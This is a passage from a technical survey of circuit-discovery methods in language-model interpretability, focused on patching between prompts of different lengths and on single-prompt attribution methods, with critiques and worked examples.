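A schema allows spans of any length but fixes their order, because attention only reads from earlier positions. An edge from the indirect object to the subject's first mention can exist in ABBA sentences, but in BABA sentences it would have to run backwards. Haklay and colleagues therefore separated the two orders. "Gave Mary a drink" and "gave a drink to Mary" need separate schemas for the same reason. A dataset with many word orders would need many schemas, each with fewer prompts to average over.

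Researchers also have no standard way to choose between schemas. The Greater-Than result suggests that a token with its own role should have its own span, but a researcher may not know which tokens those are before finding the circuit. Very fine spans are harder to apply to varied sentences, and very coarse ones bring back the problems of adding up scores over the whole prompt. Haklay and colleagues compare schemas by the faithfulness of their circuits, which can show that one schema is better than another for a given model and task. They leave general principles for designing schemas to future work.

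The researchers' tests don't go far beyond templates either. Spans let them combine the different templates behind the Mary-and-John and WinoBias data, but they didn't try the method on ordinary text such as news articles or conversations.

### Positions with several tokens in Gemma-2

The layout of some prompts makes the spans obvious. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman et al., 2025) studies in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might list several countries with their capitals and end with a country on its own. The paper focuses on Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google.

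They treat each country as one position and each capital as another, however many tokens the names have. The separators within and between examples are positions too. For the corrupted prompts, they replace all the countries and capitals with random words but keep the separators and the number of tokens in each item. Every token therefore has a counterpart at the same token index in the other prompt, and the item boundaries match.

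Bakalova and colleagues then look for a circuit whose edges run between these positions. To ablate an edge from A to B, they replace the keys and values of A with corrupted ones when B reads from A, in every layer and head at once. Other positions still read the clean keys and values of A. This method actually patches a whole item, so it doesn't require adding up scores for separate tokens. It also keeps all edges within any item in the circuit, so it doesn't examine how the model assembles a name from its tokens.

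Earlier work suggested a simple circuit. Each answer in the prompt collects information from its own question, and the last separator gathers the results from all the examples along with the new question. Bakalova and colleagues call this the parallel circuit. They compared its accuracy with that of larger circuits in which the examples could also exchange information. These are the results with ten examples in the prompt:

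| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Circuit they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Present tense to past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Capitalise a word | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

For the countries task, the chosen circuit adds edges from each country to the next and from each capital to the next. For the capitalisation task, it adds edges from each answer to all later answers. Each test used 100 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the gaps on these two tasks are far larger. With ten examples, the circuits chosen for the 2B model also reached at least 90% of the full model's accuracy in the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma-2.

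A further experiment shows why the examples needed separate positions. Verbs like "put" have the same form in the present and past tense, so as examples they fit both the past-tense task and copying. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the full model was still 95% accurate, but the parallel circuit fell to 56%. Adding more edges between examples and separators raised the circuit's accuracy to about 90%.

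Bakalova and colleagues then changed what the last separator received from each kind of example. Accuracy stayed at 90% when the ambiguous examples sent it activations from prompts with no unambiguous verbs, but fell to 46% when the unambiguous examples sent it activations from prompts with no ambiguous verbs. Apparently, the ambiguous examples had affected the unambiguous ones around them in a way that helped the model choose the right task. An earlier circuit for the same model couldn't have shown this because it merged all the questions into one node and all the answers into another.

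The researchers later used gradient-based scores to look for the individual heads behind these edges. If an item had several tokens, they added up the scores, as Haklay and colleagues do for spans. They took absolute values first, which prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling but can still favour longer items.

### What later work has adopted

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) uses PEAP's scoring method without the schemas. It studies five language models on five text-grading tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and how positive a restaurant review is. It builds clean and corrupted prompts with matching token counts instead of dividing prompts into spans.

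Their version of the method scores crossing edges only through the values:

score = m · A(t, j) · [(v clean(j) − v corrupted(j)) · gradient at z(t)]

It can show what content a head moves between positions, but it omits the query and key edges that would help explain why the head attends where it does. The factor m is +1 or −1, depending on which prompt in the pair gets the higher rating. Half the pairs go each way, so without m the scores from the two halves could cancel.

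For 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in rating between the two prompts. For comparison, the graph for the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges. On two tasks in that model, recovery stayed near zero. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to judgment being entangled with the model's other abilities, which would make it hard to isolate in a small circuit.

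*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, also uses the word "schema", but its schemas record which column of a dataset contains the prompt and which contains the answer. The toolkit makes the clean and corrupted prompts the same length in tokens, as EAP and EAP-IG require. PEAP has the same requirement, so labelling the spans of a dataset doesn't make it possible to use "The war lasted" and "The Black Plague lasted" as a clean and corrupted pair.

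## Patching between prompts of different lengths

To patch from "The war lasted" into "The Black Plague lasted", a researcher needs a position map, a rule that matches positions in one prompt to positions in the other. The default map in patching code copies from index p to index p. Nadaf's library for reward models uses this map even when two answers differ in length, and truncates the source activations to the target's length.

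Copying activations between the two sequences changes nothing in the question they share, so the whole effect comes from the answers. The model computes its reward from the last token, and when the answers differ in length, that token may receive an activation from the middle of the other answer.

Noising can seem to give a strong result even when the map pairs the wrong positions, as with the extra "old". Denoising is usually a better test, because an activation patched into the wrong position is less likely to restore the right answer. With either method, the researcher can repeat the patch with pairings shifted by a few positions or drawn at random. If the effect stays the same, it doesn't depend on the map.

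Another check starts from a matched pair of prompts, for which the researcher already knows which token positions correspond. The researcher adds a harmless word to one prompt, patches using the position map, and compares the results with those from the original pair.

### Patching into the last token

If two prompts of different lengths both stop just before the answer, their last tokens have the same role, so a researcher can patch there without matching any other positions. This patch can show by which layer the relevant information has reached the last token, but not which position it came from. In the Mary-and-John task, it would detect the signal at "to" from around layer 7 or 8, but would not show that the signal had earlier been at the second "John".

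In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) kept the last token as the destination but took activations from any token of another run. They gave two models the 1,319 test questions from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, once with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and once with a prompt asking for only the final number. Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.6% correctly with reasoning and 8.7% without it. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 89.2% correctly with reasoning and 19.8% without it.

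The researchers stored the residual vector of every token in the written reasoning. They copied one vector at a time into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue writing. They did this for every reasoning token at every second layer and at the final layer. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5% of the questions in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen. The six exceptions in Llama were all questions it had also got wrong with reasoning.

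These percentages come from a very large search, since a 200-token solution gives over 3,000 patches to try in Llama. To check that the content of the vectors mattered, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced each vector with a noisier one of the same length:

| Cosine similarity to the original vector | Patches that still gave the right answer |
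|---|---|
| 1.00 (unchanged) | 100% |
| 0.75 | 82.5% |
| 0.50 | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 33.3% |
| 0.00 (random direction) | 20.7% |

The content clearly matters, but the control also weakens the 99.5% figure. Each question had about 650 successful patches on average, and random vectors still worked in a fifth of them, so a search with random vectors might have solved most of the questions at least once. The researchers left failed patches out of the control because noise could make some of them succeed by chance, but judging the result of the search requires counting those chance successes.

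The success rates of different groups of patches are more informative. In Llama, 33.6% of patches from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded, compared with 22.0% from the last quarter. Patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, and patches from numbers used in a calculation only 13.2%.

One explanation is that early tokens and verbs contain more information about the solution. Another is that they switch the model from answering directly to reasoning step by step. The question is still in the target prompt, so the model could then work out the answer itself. Patched runs were right 62.5% of the time when they wrote out a full solution and 10.8% of the time when they gave only an answer, which is not much better than Llama's 8.7% without a patch.

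Patching in random vectors can't distinguish these explanations, but patching in vectors from the reasoning about a different question could. If the vectors from the other question worked equally well, the successful patches would mostly be prompting the model to reason.

The experiment gives little evidence about where the direct-answer run would normally use such information. Mehrafarin and colleagues chose the last position because patches there had the largest effect in a trial on 64 questions. This is unsurprising, since the model predicts the next token from that position. Even in the source run, a successful patch from a verb doesn't show that the model solved anything at the verb, because the verb's vector also contains information from earlier tokens.

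### Shifting by a known number of tokens

If two prompts differ only by some added text, the researcher can map their positions exactly. With the extra "old", every position t from 7 on in the clean prompt corresponds to t + 1 in the corrupted one, and "old" itself has no counterpart.

In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) used an offset to match token positions when studying soft prefixes. A soft prefix is a short series of trained vectors placed before the prompt's embeddings, and these vectors don't correspond to any words. Chen trained prefixes to make language models change correct judgments about syllogisms, for example by calling a valid argument invalid. A prefix of m vectors moves the rest of the prompt m places to the right, so position i in the run without the prefix corresponds to position i + m in the run with it.

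Chen copied activations from the plain run into the prefixed run at one layer and measured how much of the prefix's effect this removed:

restored = (M prefixed − M patched) / (M prefixed − M plain)

M is the score of the answer that the prefix favours minus the score of the correct answer. A value of 1 means that the patch removed the whole effect. These are the results at the latest layer tested:

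| Model | Cases | Layer | All prompt tokens | Answer token | Syllogism tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 MoE | 36 | 35 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32 of 36 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48 | 53 of 60 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The answer token is the last token before the model answers. Chen left out the final layer because patching the answer token there is close to reading out the plain run's answer.

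In one group of 24 cases, a prefix made Gemma call valid arguments invalid. Restoring all the prompt tokens removed 0.786 of the effect, and restoring only the answer token removed 0.012. After all the prompt tokens are restored, the patched layer differs from the plain run only in the prefix vectors, which Chen never patched, and the shift in position. The remaining 0.214 must come from one or both of these differences, most likely because later layers still attend to the prefix.

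After the narrow patch, the last few layers rebuilt nearly the whole effect at the answer token. The prefix alone could apparently rebuild only about a fifth of it, so most of the rest probably came from other prompt tokens, possibly the instruction, the explanation of the answer labels or the cue for an answer. Chen didn't patch these parts separately, and notes that the broad patch can't show which token is responsible.

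An offset map requires that the text after the shift be identical in both prompts and that the shift itself have little effect. The first condition holds here. Random prefixes provide some evidence for the second, since they also shift the prompt but changed Gemma's final margin by only 0.21 on average. The prefixes that most reliably flipped answers changed it by 18.28.

The plain run could also be replaced as the source by a run with a random prefix of the same length, so that every token has the same index in both runs. A researcher could test the pairing by using i + m + 1 in place of i + m. The answer position would then receive the vector of the token before it, and a good result should disappear.

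Matching tokens by offset could recover some of the cases that *Spontaneous Context Restoration* excluded. Its patching experiments compare positions where damage changed the token with positions where it didn't. When the researchers delete words or add distracting text, they know what they changed, so they can match each surviving word to its exact counterpart at a known offset. That would be enough to patch the undamaged positions, but not the damaged ones, because a deleted word has no position in the shorter prompt to receive its activation.

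### Padding each part of the prompt

Padding the shorter prompt with filler tokens makes the lengths equal. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used padding in testing whether written reasoning affects the answers of three small models distilled from DeepSeek R1. The questions came in pairs, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. Each model wrote reasoning and an answer for both questions, and the two texts usually differed in length.

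The researchers made the texts comparable in three steps:

1. They replaced the endings of the reasoning and the answer with standard phrases.
2. They put padding tokens at the start of each segment of the shorter text until the segments had equal lengths.
3. They discarded samples with an absolute logit difference above 5 after padding.

Suppose a model's reasoning has 300 tokens for the pentagon and 340 for the hexagon. Adding 40 padding tokens before the shorter reasoning aligns the closing phrases, but the sentences before them still don't match. Zhang and colleagues patched only the closing phrase of the reasoning and a few tokens at the end of the answer, where the positions did correspond.

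In the main example, patching the token that distinguished the two conclusions recovered up to about half the logit difference. In later layers, this effect faded and patches near the end of the answer began to work. The stated conclusion of the reasoning therefore affects the final answer. The experiment can't show which earlier steps mattered, because the tokens in those steps have no counterparts in the other prompt.

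Padding can change the runs being compared. If the model can attend to the padding tokens, it processes a long stretch of filler in the middle of its text, something it probably never encountered in training. If the code masks these tokens from attention, they may still take up position numbers and so place the reasoning farther from the question than it was when the model wrote it. Either way, the stored activations come from a different run than the one that produced the text.

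Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that padding may change the predicted answer, and they introduced the cut-off of 5 to control for this. This check is fairly indirect. They define the logit difference as one answer's logit minus the other's, so a large absolute value normally means the model strongly prefers one answer. If padding moved the difference from +2 to −2, the model's answer would flip, but the sample would still pass. Comparing each prompt's logit difference before and after padding would catch this.

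Of 200 generated question pairs, 103 had candidate answers that were single tokens in all three models, so the sample was already small before the cut-off. Removing responses that were too long left 59 pairs for the Llama-based model, 67 for the larger Qwen-based model and 22 for the smaller Qwen-based one.

The researchers could have paired the same positions without padding. The standard phrases have the same length, so counting back from the end of each segment gives an exact offset. To measure the harm from padding, someone could take two prompts that already match, add the same filler to both and repeat the experiment. Any change in the patching results would come from the padding.

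*The Point of No Return* uses extra honest sentences instead of filler. Shuffling the honest tokens before copying them would test whether the pairing matters. If the effect were equally strong, it would mean that matching the j-th tokens contributed nothing.

### Interpolating between anchors

Researchers can match token positions exactly at section headings that both prompts share. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses these headings as anchors in prompts that ask a Qwen model to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, often with a deadline. The deadlines range from seconds to centuries and can take different numbers of tokens. The anchors include headings such as CONSTRAINT and ACTION, as well as the option labels, amounts of money and times.

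Between two anchors, the researchers stretch or shrink the text evenly. If source positions a and b correspond to target positions a′ and b′, a source position p between them maps to

p′ = a′ + (p − a) / (b − a) × (b′ − a′)

For example, suppose source positions 10 and 16 correspond to target positions 10 and 19. Six steps in the source then cover nine in the target, so source position 12 maps to target position 10 + (2/6) × 9 = 13.

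Suppose that the text between the anchors is "within eight months of today" in one prompt and "within two and a half years of today" in the other, with one token per word. The map gives these pairs:

| Source position | Source token | Maps to | Target token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | : | 10 | : |
| 11 | within | 11.5 | within / two |
| 12 | eight | 13 | and |
| 13 | months | 14.5 | a / half |
| 14 | of | 16 | years |
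| 15 | today | 17.5 | of / today |
| 16 | ACTION | 19 | ACTION |

Three of the results fall halfway between two tokens. The paper's formula limits results to valid positions but has no rule for rounding them. Rounding down would leave target positions 12, 15 and 18 without a patch, and rounding up would leave out 11, 14 and 17.

A bigger problem is that "and" in the longer phrase has no true counterpart in the shorter one. At the input to the first layer, patching position 12 into position 13 would be the same as running the model on "within two eight a half years of today". The result would show the effect of a misplaced number rather than the effect of changing the deadline.

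In later layers, "months" and "years" would make a better pair, because each is the first token whose activations can encode the whole duration. Interpolation doesn't pair them because it uses only each token's distance from the anchors. To compare the deadlines, one could treat each duration as a labelled span or patch only its last token.

The map is most reliable where the wording between two anchors is the same in both prompts, because each token then maps to its exact counterpart. Placing anchors at the times and amounts of money keeps the stretched segments short. Patching a whole segment should therefore be fairly safe, but the result of patching a single token within a stretched segment could be misleading.

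Leaving a section out of one prompt creates a larger difference in length. In a worked example from the study, one prompt has an eight-month deadline and its partner has none, a difference of 24 tokens. Interpolation cannot give those tokens a counterpart. This problem affects only four of the study's 71 usable pairs. Both prompts have a deadline in 57 pairs, and neither has one in 10.

A second experiment in the study uses 160 pairs of 34-token prompts, in which the model must classify goals as short-term or long-term. In both experiments, the attention output of layer 24 ranks above that of every other layer, so this finding probably doesn't depend on interpolation. The most important MLPs differ between the experiments, but the tasks differ too, so we can't tell whether the map caused the difference.

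A direct test would keep the anchors in place and shift the positions between them by two or three tokens. If the results stayed the same, the experiment couldn't distinguish tokens within a segment, and the researchers should report one score for the whole segment. Pairing the wrong headings, such as OBJECTIVE with ACTION, would test the anchors themselves.

### Learning which tokens to pair

When the prompts share no headings, a researcher can train a second network to choose which token positions to pair. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Llama-3-8B. In its main example, the source prompt is "I love Paris" and the prompt that receives the patch is "Vienna is in". The second network also gets a description of what to transfer, "The country of a city". If this network finds the right activations, patching should make Llama continue "Vienna is in" with "France".

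The name comes from distributed alignment search (DAS), an earlier method that learns which directions in an activation represent a concept. A researcher using DAS has to choose the token positions or search through them. HyperDAS chooses both the positions and the directions, one layer at a time:

1. The network reads the description, attends to Llama's activations on both prompts and produces a vector for the concept.
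2. It uses this vector to score every pairing of a target token with a source token.
3. It selects 128 directions from the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's residual stream.
4. It replaces the target token's values along those directions with values from the source.

The scores form a matrix G, with one row per target token and one column per source token. An extra column stands for no intervention. These weights are invented:

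| Target token | I | love | Paris | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vie | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| nna | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| is | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| in | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

During training, each target token receives a blend of activations:

blend(b) = G(b, none) · target(b) + Σ G(b, c) · source(c), summed over source tokens c

patched(b) = target(b) + RᵀR [blend(b) − target(b)]

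The rows of R are the selected directions, so the second line leaves everything outside them unchanged. A weight of 1 in the last column leaves the whole token unchanged.

Soft weights allow training by gradient descent, but they also let one source token affect many target tokens. Sun and colleagues therefore add a sparsity loss. They total the weights in each source token's column, sum the totals that exceed 1, and divide by the number of source tokens. Here only the "Paris" column exceeds 1, with a total of 1.35, so the loss is 1.35 / 3 = 0.45. The loss has a weight of 0 for the first half of training, which then rises gradually to 1.5.

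At test time, the method keeps a pair only if its score is the highest for both its target token and its source token. In the example, "nna" and "Paris" become a pair with a weight of 1, and the other target tokens get no intervention. The method can keep several pairs in longer prompts, and the trained network selected more than one token 53% of the time.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark for changing one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, patching the country from a prompt about Paris into a prompt about Vienna should change the country the model gives for Vienna, but not the latitude. The cause score is the share of patches that change the intended attribute, and the iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The table gives the average of the two scores. The baseline always uses the last token of the name in both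 prompts.

| Domain | Fixed tokens | HyperDAS | Symmetric HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureates | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Occupations | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Physical objects | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Verbs | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |
| Average | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

Most of the gain comes from cities and verbs. A single network trained on all five domains averaged 80.7. HyperDAS also adapts the directions to each case, so the gain can't be attributed to pairing alone. When trained on a single attribute, HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation as the baseline.

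The symmetric version of HyperDAS tests whether the learned pairs make sense as a position map. If a token stores a city's country, the method should read the country from that token and write it to the corresponding token in the other prompt. Ordinary HyperDAS isn't required to do this, and for city names with three tokens, it usually read from the last token of the source name but wrote to the second-to-last token of the target name. The symmetric version used the last token in both and scored slightly higher on cities, but much worse on verbs.

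The ordinary version may simply have learned a convenient place to write, from which Llama can pass the information to later tokens. Its choices near the end of the model are even harder to interpret. At layer 29, it often wrote to punctuation in JSON-formatted prompts. Llama might actually store attributes there, but a high RAVEL score can't establish this because the benchmark only measures whether the output changes as intended.

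Sun and colleagues worry that a powerful learned method may inject new information into the model instead of finding what is already there, and their tests with the sparsity loss show why. They trained the network on occupations with no sparsity loss, a moderate amount and too much. With soft weights, all three versions scored about 94%. But without the loss, one source token affected most of the target prompt, and with too much of it, the network blended all the source activations. Only the moderate version still worked when a firm one-to-one choice replaced the soft weights, which revealed that the other two maps were bad despite their high training scores.

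The researchers also found that the network could take a shortcut. If the description specified latitude but the target prompt called for a country, the network could detect the mismatch and make no intervention. This would leave the country unchanged even though the network hadn't found where Llama represents latitude. The researchers prevented this by hiding the part of the target prompt that names the attribute.

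Sun and colleagues used separate prompts for training and testing, which guards against memorised prompts but not against injection. Keeping the learned directions and shuffling the pairs would show how much the score depends on the map. Another control would assign each city a random country and train the network to produce those false answers. If the network also succeeded on cities it hadn't seen in training, the test would be leaking answers to it. If it succeeded only on its training cities, that would show it can supply answers that aren't in Llama, and its score on true countries would be weaker evidence about Llama.

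## Finding circuits without a corrupted prompt

Activation patching requires a position map because it copies activations from one prompt into another. Methods that use a single prompt don't need one. The simplest of these ablate components using replacement values that don't come from a corrupted run.

### Zeros and pooled means

Zero ablation works on a prompt of any length because the replacement value is the same at every position. But it also removes a component's average output, which later components may rely on. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that it may also produce activations unlike any the model normally has. Zero ablation is safer for the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are already zero on most tokens.

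A researcher can preserve some of that average by taking the mean of the component's output over all positions in all prompts:

μ = (1/T) Σ a(i, t), summed over every prompt i and position t

Here T is the total number of tokens. The pooled mean is a single vector, so no position needs a counterpart in another prompt. But it still destroys whatever the component does at a particular place in the sentence. Suppose a head writes a signal of strength 4 for "a name comes next" at the last token of a 14-token sentence and nothing elsewhere. A per-position mean would keep the 4 at the last token. The pooled mean puts 4/14, or about 0.29, at every position, so the last token loses most of the signal and the other 13 gain a little. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" could stay the same despite this damage, because the signal raises both names' logits equally.

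The pooled mean also erases information about position, and this can be useful. It should reveal the purely positional edge that patching missed in Miller and colleagues' tiny compiled transformer, because it would give that edge the same value at every position.

### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, used no replacement values. They ran the model once and measured how much each component contributed to the residual stream.

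The graph has two nodes per layer at each position: the residual vector after attention and the residual vector after the MLP. Each of these vectors is a sum. The vector after attention is the earlier residual vector plus a separate term for every head and every position that head reads from. The method treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, so each head term is a weight times a transformed vector.

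An edge's importance depends on how close its vector z is to the sum y:

closeness(z) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

importance(z) = closeness(z) / total closeness of all the vectors in the sum

The bars mean adding up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Here is an invented example in which three vectors add up to (4, 2), which has a size of 6:

| Incoming vector | Distance from the sum | Closeness | Importance |
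|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 1 | 5 | 0.71 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |
| (−1, 0) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The last vector gets zero importance, even though removing it would change the sum to (5, 2). A component that cancels part of what other components wrote can therefore be left out of the graph.

To build the graph, Ferrando and Voita start from the final residual vector at the last position. They keep the incoming edges whose importance is above a threshold (0.03 in their main GPT-2 experiments), then do the same for the nodes those edges come from. Because they start from the whole vector rather than the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", the graph can include components that contribute to the prediction without favoring either name.

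Ferrando and Voita's method took about 5 seconds on 50 Mary-and-John prompts, while ACDC, which patches edges one by one, took 8 minutes. Ferrando and Voita got the ACDC time from its creators, so the hardware may have differed. EAP would be closer in speed, since it also needs only a few passes through the model.

The routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found, but they also included several heads that were active on nearly every prompt and weren't in the known circuit. When Ferrando and Voita traced the three-name sentences and subtracted how often each head appeared there, these extra heads disappeared. This comparison uses a second set of prompts, but the tokens don't have to line up because it only compares how often heads appear.

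On the Greater-Than task, the heads in the known circuit stayed important when the starting year ended in "01", which is the usual corruption, but became less important when it ended in "00". Ferrando and Voita argue that "01" still requires a comparison, because "00" would be a wrong answer, and that patching results are fragile if they depend on such choices. But a head can make up the same share of the residual stream in two prompts while carrying different content. Patching is sensitive to that content, so the two results don't contradict each other.

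The method's main advantage is that it works on ordinary text. Ferrando and Voita applied it to Llama 2 7B on 1,000 web sentences, for which no one could have built matched corrupted prompts. Heads that attend to the previous token were important throughout, as were heads that join the pieces of a split word. For function words such as prepositions, the pattern of important components was distinctive enough to identify the word's part of speech.

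A vector with high importance makes up much of a sum, but this doesn't prove that the answer depends on it. In *Attention as a Routing Graph*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) add a test for this dependence. They score each attention edge by its weight times the length of the value vector. Starting from the last token, they take the 15 strongest incoming edges and work backwards for four steps. They then switch off the selected edges and compare the damage with the damage from switching off random sets of the same size.

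On 100 Mary-and-John prompts in GPT-2 small, switching off the selected edges (195 on average) lowered the logit difference by 5.30, compared with 0.13 for random edges. The method was less reliable in GPT-2 medium on a task that involved copying a repeated pattern, where random edges did at least as much damage as the selected ones on 19 of 100 prompts. Manvi and Tajreen point out that the selected edges carry far more attention than random ones, so part of the gap comes from how much attention was removed. They didn't run a control that removed equal amounts of attention.

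Contextual decomposition also divides up a single run, using equations to isolate what each part of the model contributes to later parts. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applies these equations recursively and then prunes the result. The method needs no hand-made examples and can produce circuits of individual heads at specific positions.

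### Tracing why a head attends

Information Flow Routes takes the attention weights as given, so it can show that a Name Mover Head read from "Mary" but not why. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, which also uses one forward pass but traces the causes of attention.

Leaving out a constant factor, a head's raw attention score is

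s(t, j) = x(t)ᵀ Ω x(j), where Ω = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The matrices W_Q and W_K produce the query and the key. A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits Ω into pairs of directions, one for the reading position and one for the position it reads from:

s(t, j) = Σ σ(k) · [x(t) · u(k)] · [v(k) · x(j)], summed over pairs k

A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. The residual vector x(t) is itself a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the score breaks down into one contribution for every combination of component and direction. Franco and colleagues call these contributions signals, and trace them as follows:

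1. Choose a head and two positions, such as a Name Mover Head at "to" that attends to "Mary".
2. Score each signal by its effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients. A signal that raises the scores of all tokens equally gets no credit, because the softmax then gives the same weights.
3. Remove signals, starting with the highest-scoring, until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. Add the removed signals to the graph as edges, and repeat the process for the heads that wrote them.

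The threshold depends on how many tokens the head can attend to. For the Mary-and-John task, it is 2.5 divided by that number, or about 0.18 at position 13. The method handles the position being read from similarly, by removing a component's signal from all the tokens that compete for attention.

Removing a signal is a narrow form of zero ablation that affects a single direction in one component's output. When Franco and colleagues removed signals on the Mary-and-John task, the residual stream barely changed direction, with a cosine similarity near 0.99, yet the model's performance often changed measurably. Tracing guarantees only that a signal affects attention, so this experiment was a way to test whether it also affects the answer.

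The resulting graphs are small. On the Mary-and-John task, they averaged 154 edges in GPT-2 small and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 639 and 7,086 for the method's predecessor. An MLP can appear as the source of a signal, but ACC++ doesn't trace what caused the MLP to write that signal. The threshold is also a rule of thumb, and lowering it produces larger graphs.

### Attribution graphs

By contrast, the attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explain what passes through the MLPs but not why heads attend where they do. The Anthropic researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs with a large set of sparsely active features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

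With these features in place of the MLPs, the best version for an 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining errors back in and freeze the attention weights and the denominators used in normalisation. The new model's output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is linear:

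edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The graph's nodes are the active features at each position, the tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function. Unlike the importances in Information Flow Routes, edges can be negative, so the graph also shows when one feature suppresses another. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and keeps about 80% of the explained behaviour.

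In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for saying each word's first letter in the right place. "National" has almost no influence. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph doesn't show because the attention weights are frozen.

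Two models can produce the same output through different mechanisms. To test whether the mechanisms match, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in the original model and checked whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

Training the transcoder takes a lot of compute, but other researchers can reuse it for any number of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that builds these graphs for popular open models. According to Neuronpedia, which hosts an interface for exploring the graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since worked together to replicate and extend the method.

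### Neurons with a baseline of zero

Arora and colleagues avoid the cost of training a transcoder by using the model's own neurons as nodes. In the version that needs a second prompt, a neuron's score is close to an EAP score:

score = [v(clean) − v(corrupted)] · gradient

Without a second prompt, they replace the corrupted activation with zero:

score = v(clean) · gradient

The gradient comes from a simplified version of the model that treats the attention weights, the normalisation denominators and part of each activation function as constants. It needs one backward pass, while the integrated gradients used for comparison need ten.

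They tested both versions on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. With prompt pairs, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful. Without pairs, circuits of neurons were still much smaller than circuits built from the outputs of MLPs or attention layers, and the simplified gradient still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The sentences came from the same four templates in both cases, so this only tests the effect of removing the corrupted prompt. The metric also compared a singular verb with a plural one, so it still required a second answer even without a second prompt.

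A zero baseline changes which neurons rank highly. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "The keys" and 2.9 for "The key", and the gradient is 1, the paired score is 0.1 and the unpaired score is 3. The neuron may well be necessary, but it hardly distinguishes singular from plural.

Arora and colleagues also traced questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", using the sum of the five highest logits as the metric. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold, and the researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. The selection relied on human judgement, but the effect of suppressing the neurons supports their descriptions.

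### Spectral Circuit Analysis

Each graph so far describes one prompt. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which uses many prompts from the start and lets their wording vary. SCA uses the gradients of the model's parameters instead of its activations.

These gradients have no position axis, because a model applies the same weights at every position. If a weight matrix W turns x(t) into y(t) = W x(t), its gradient is

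gradient for W = Σ δ(t) x(t)ᵀ, summed over positions t

where δ(t) is the gradient of the loss at y(t). The sum has the shape of W however many tokens the prompt contains. For the value matrix of one head in GPT-2 small, that is 768 by 64 numbers for a prompt of 14 tokens or 40. "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and "It was the war that ran from the year 1741 until the year 17" therefore give gradients that a researcher can average entry by entry.

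The method divides the model into units. Each attention head is one unit, made up of its value and output matrices, and each MLP provides two. It has three stages:

1. **Average over paraphrases.** Zhang and colleagues use 100 examples of a task with five paraphrases each. They compute a gradient for every paraphrase and average the five, so that effects of the wording tend to cancel.
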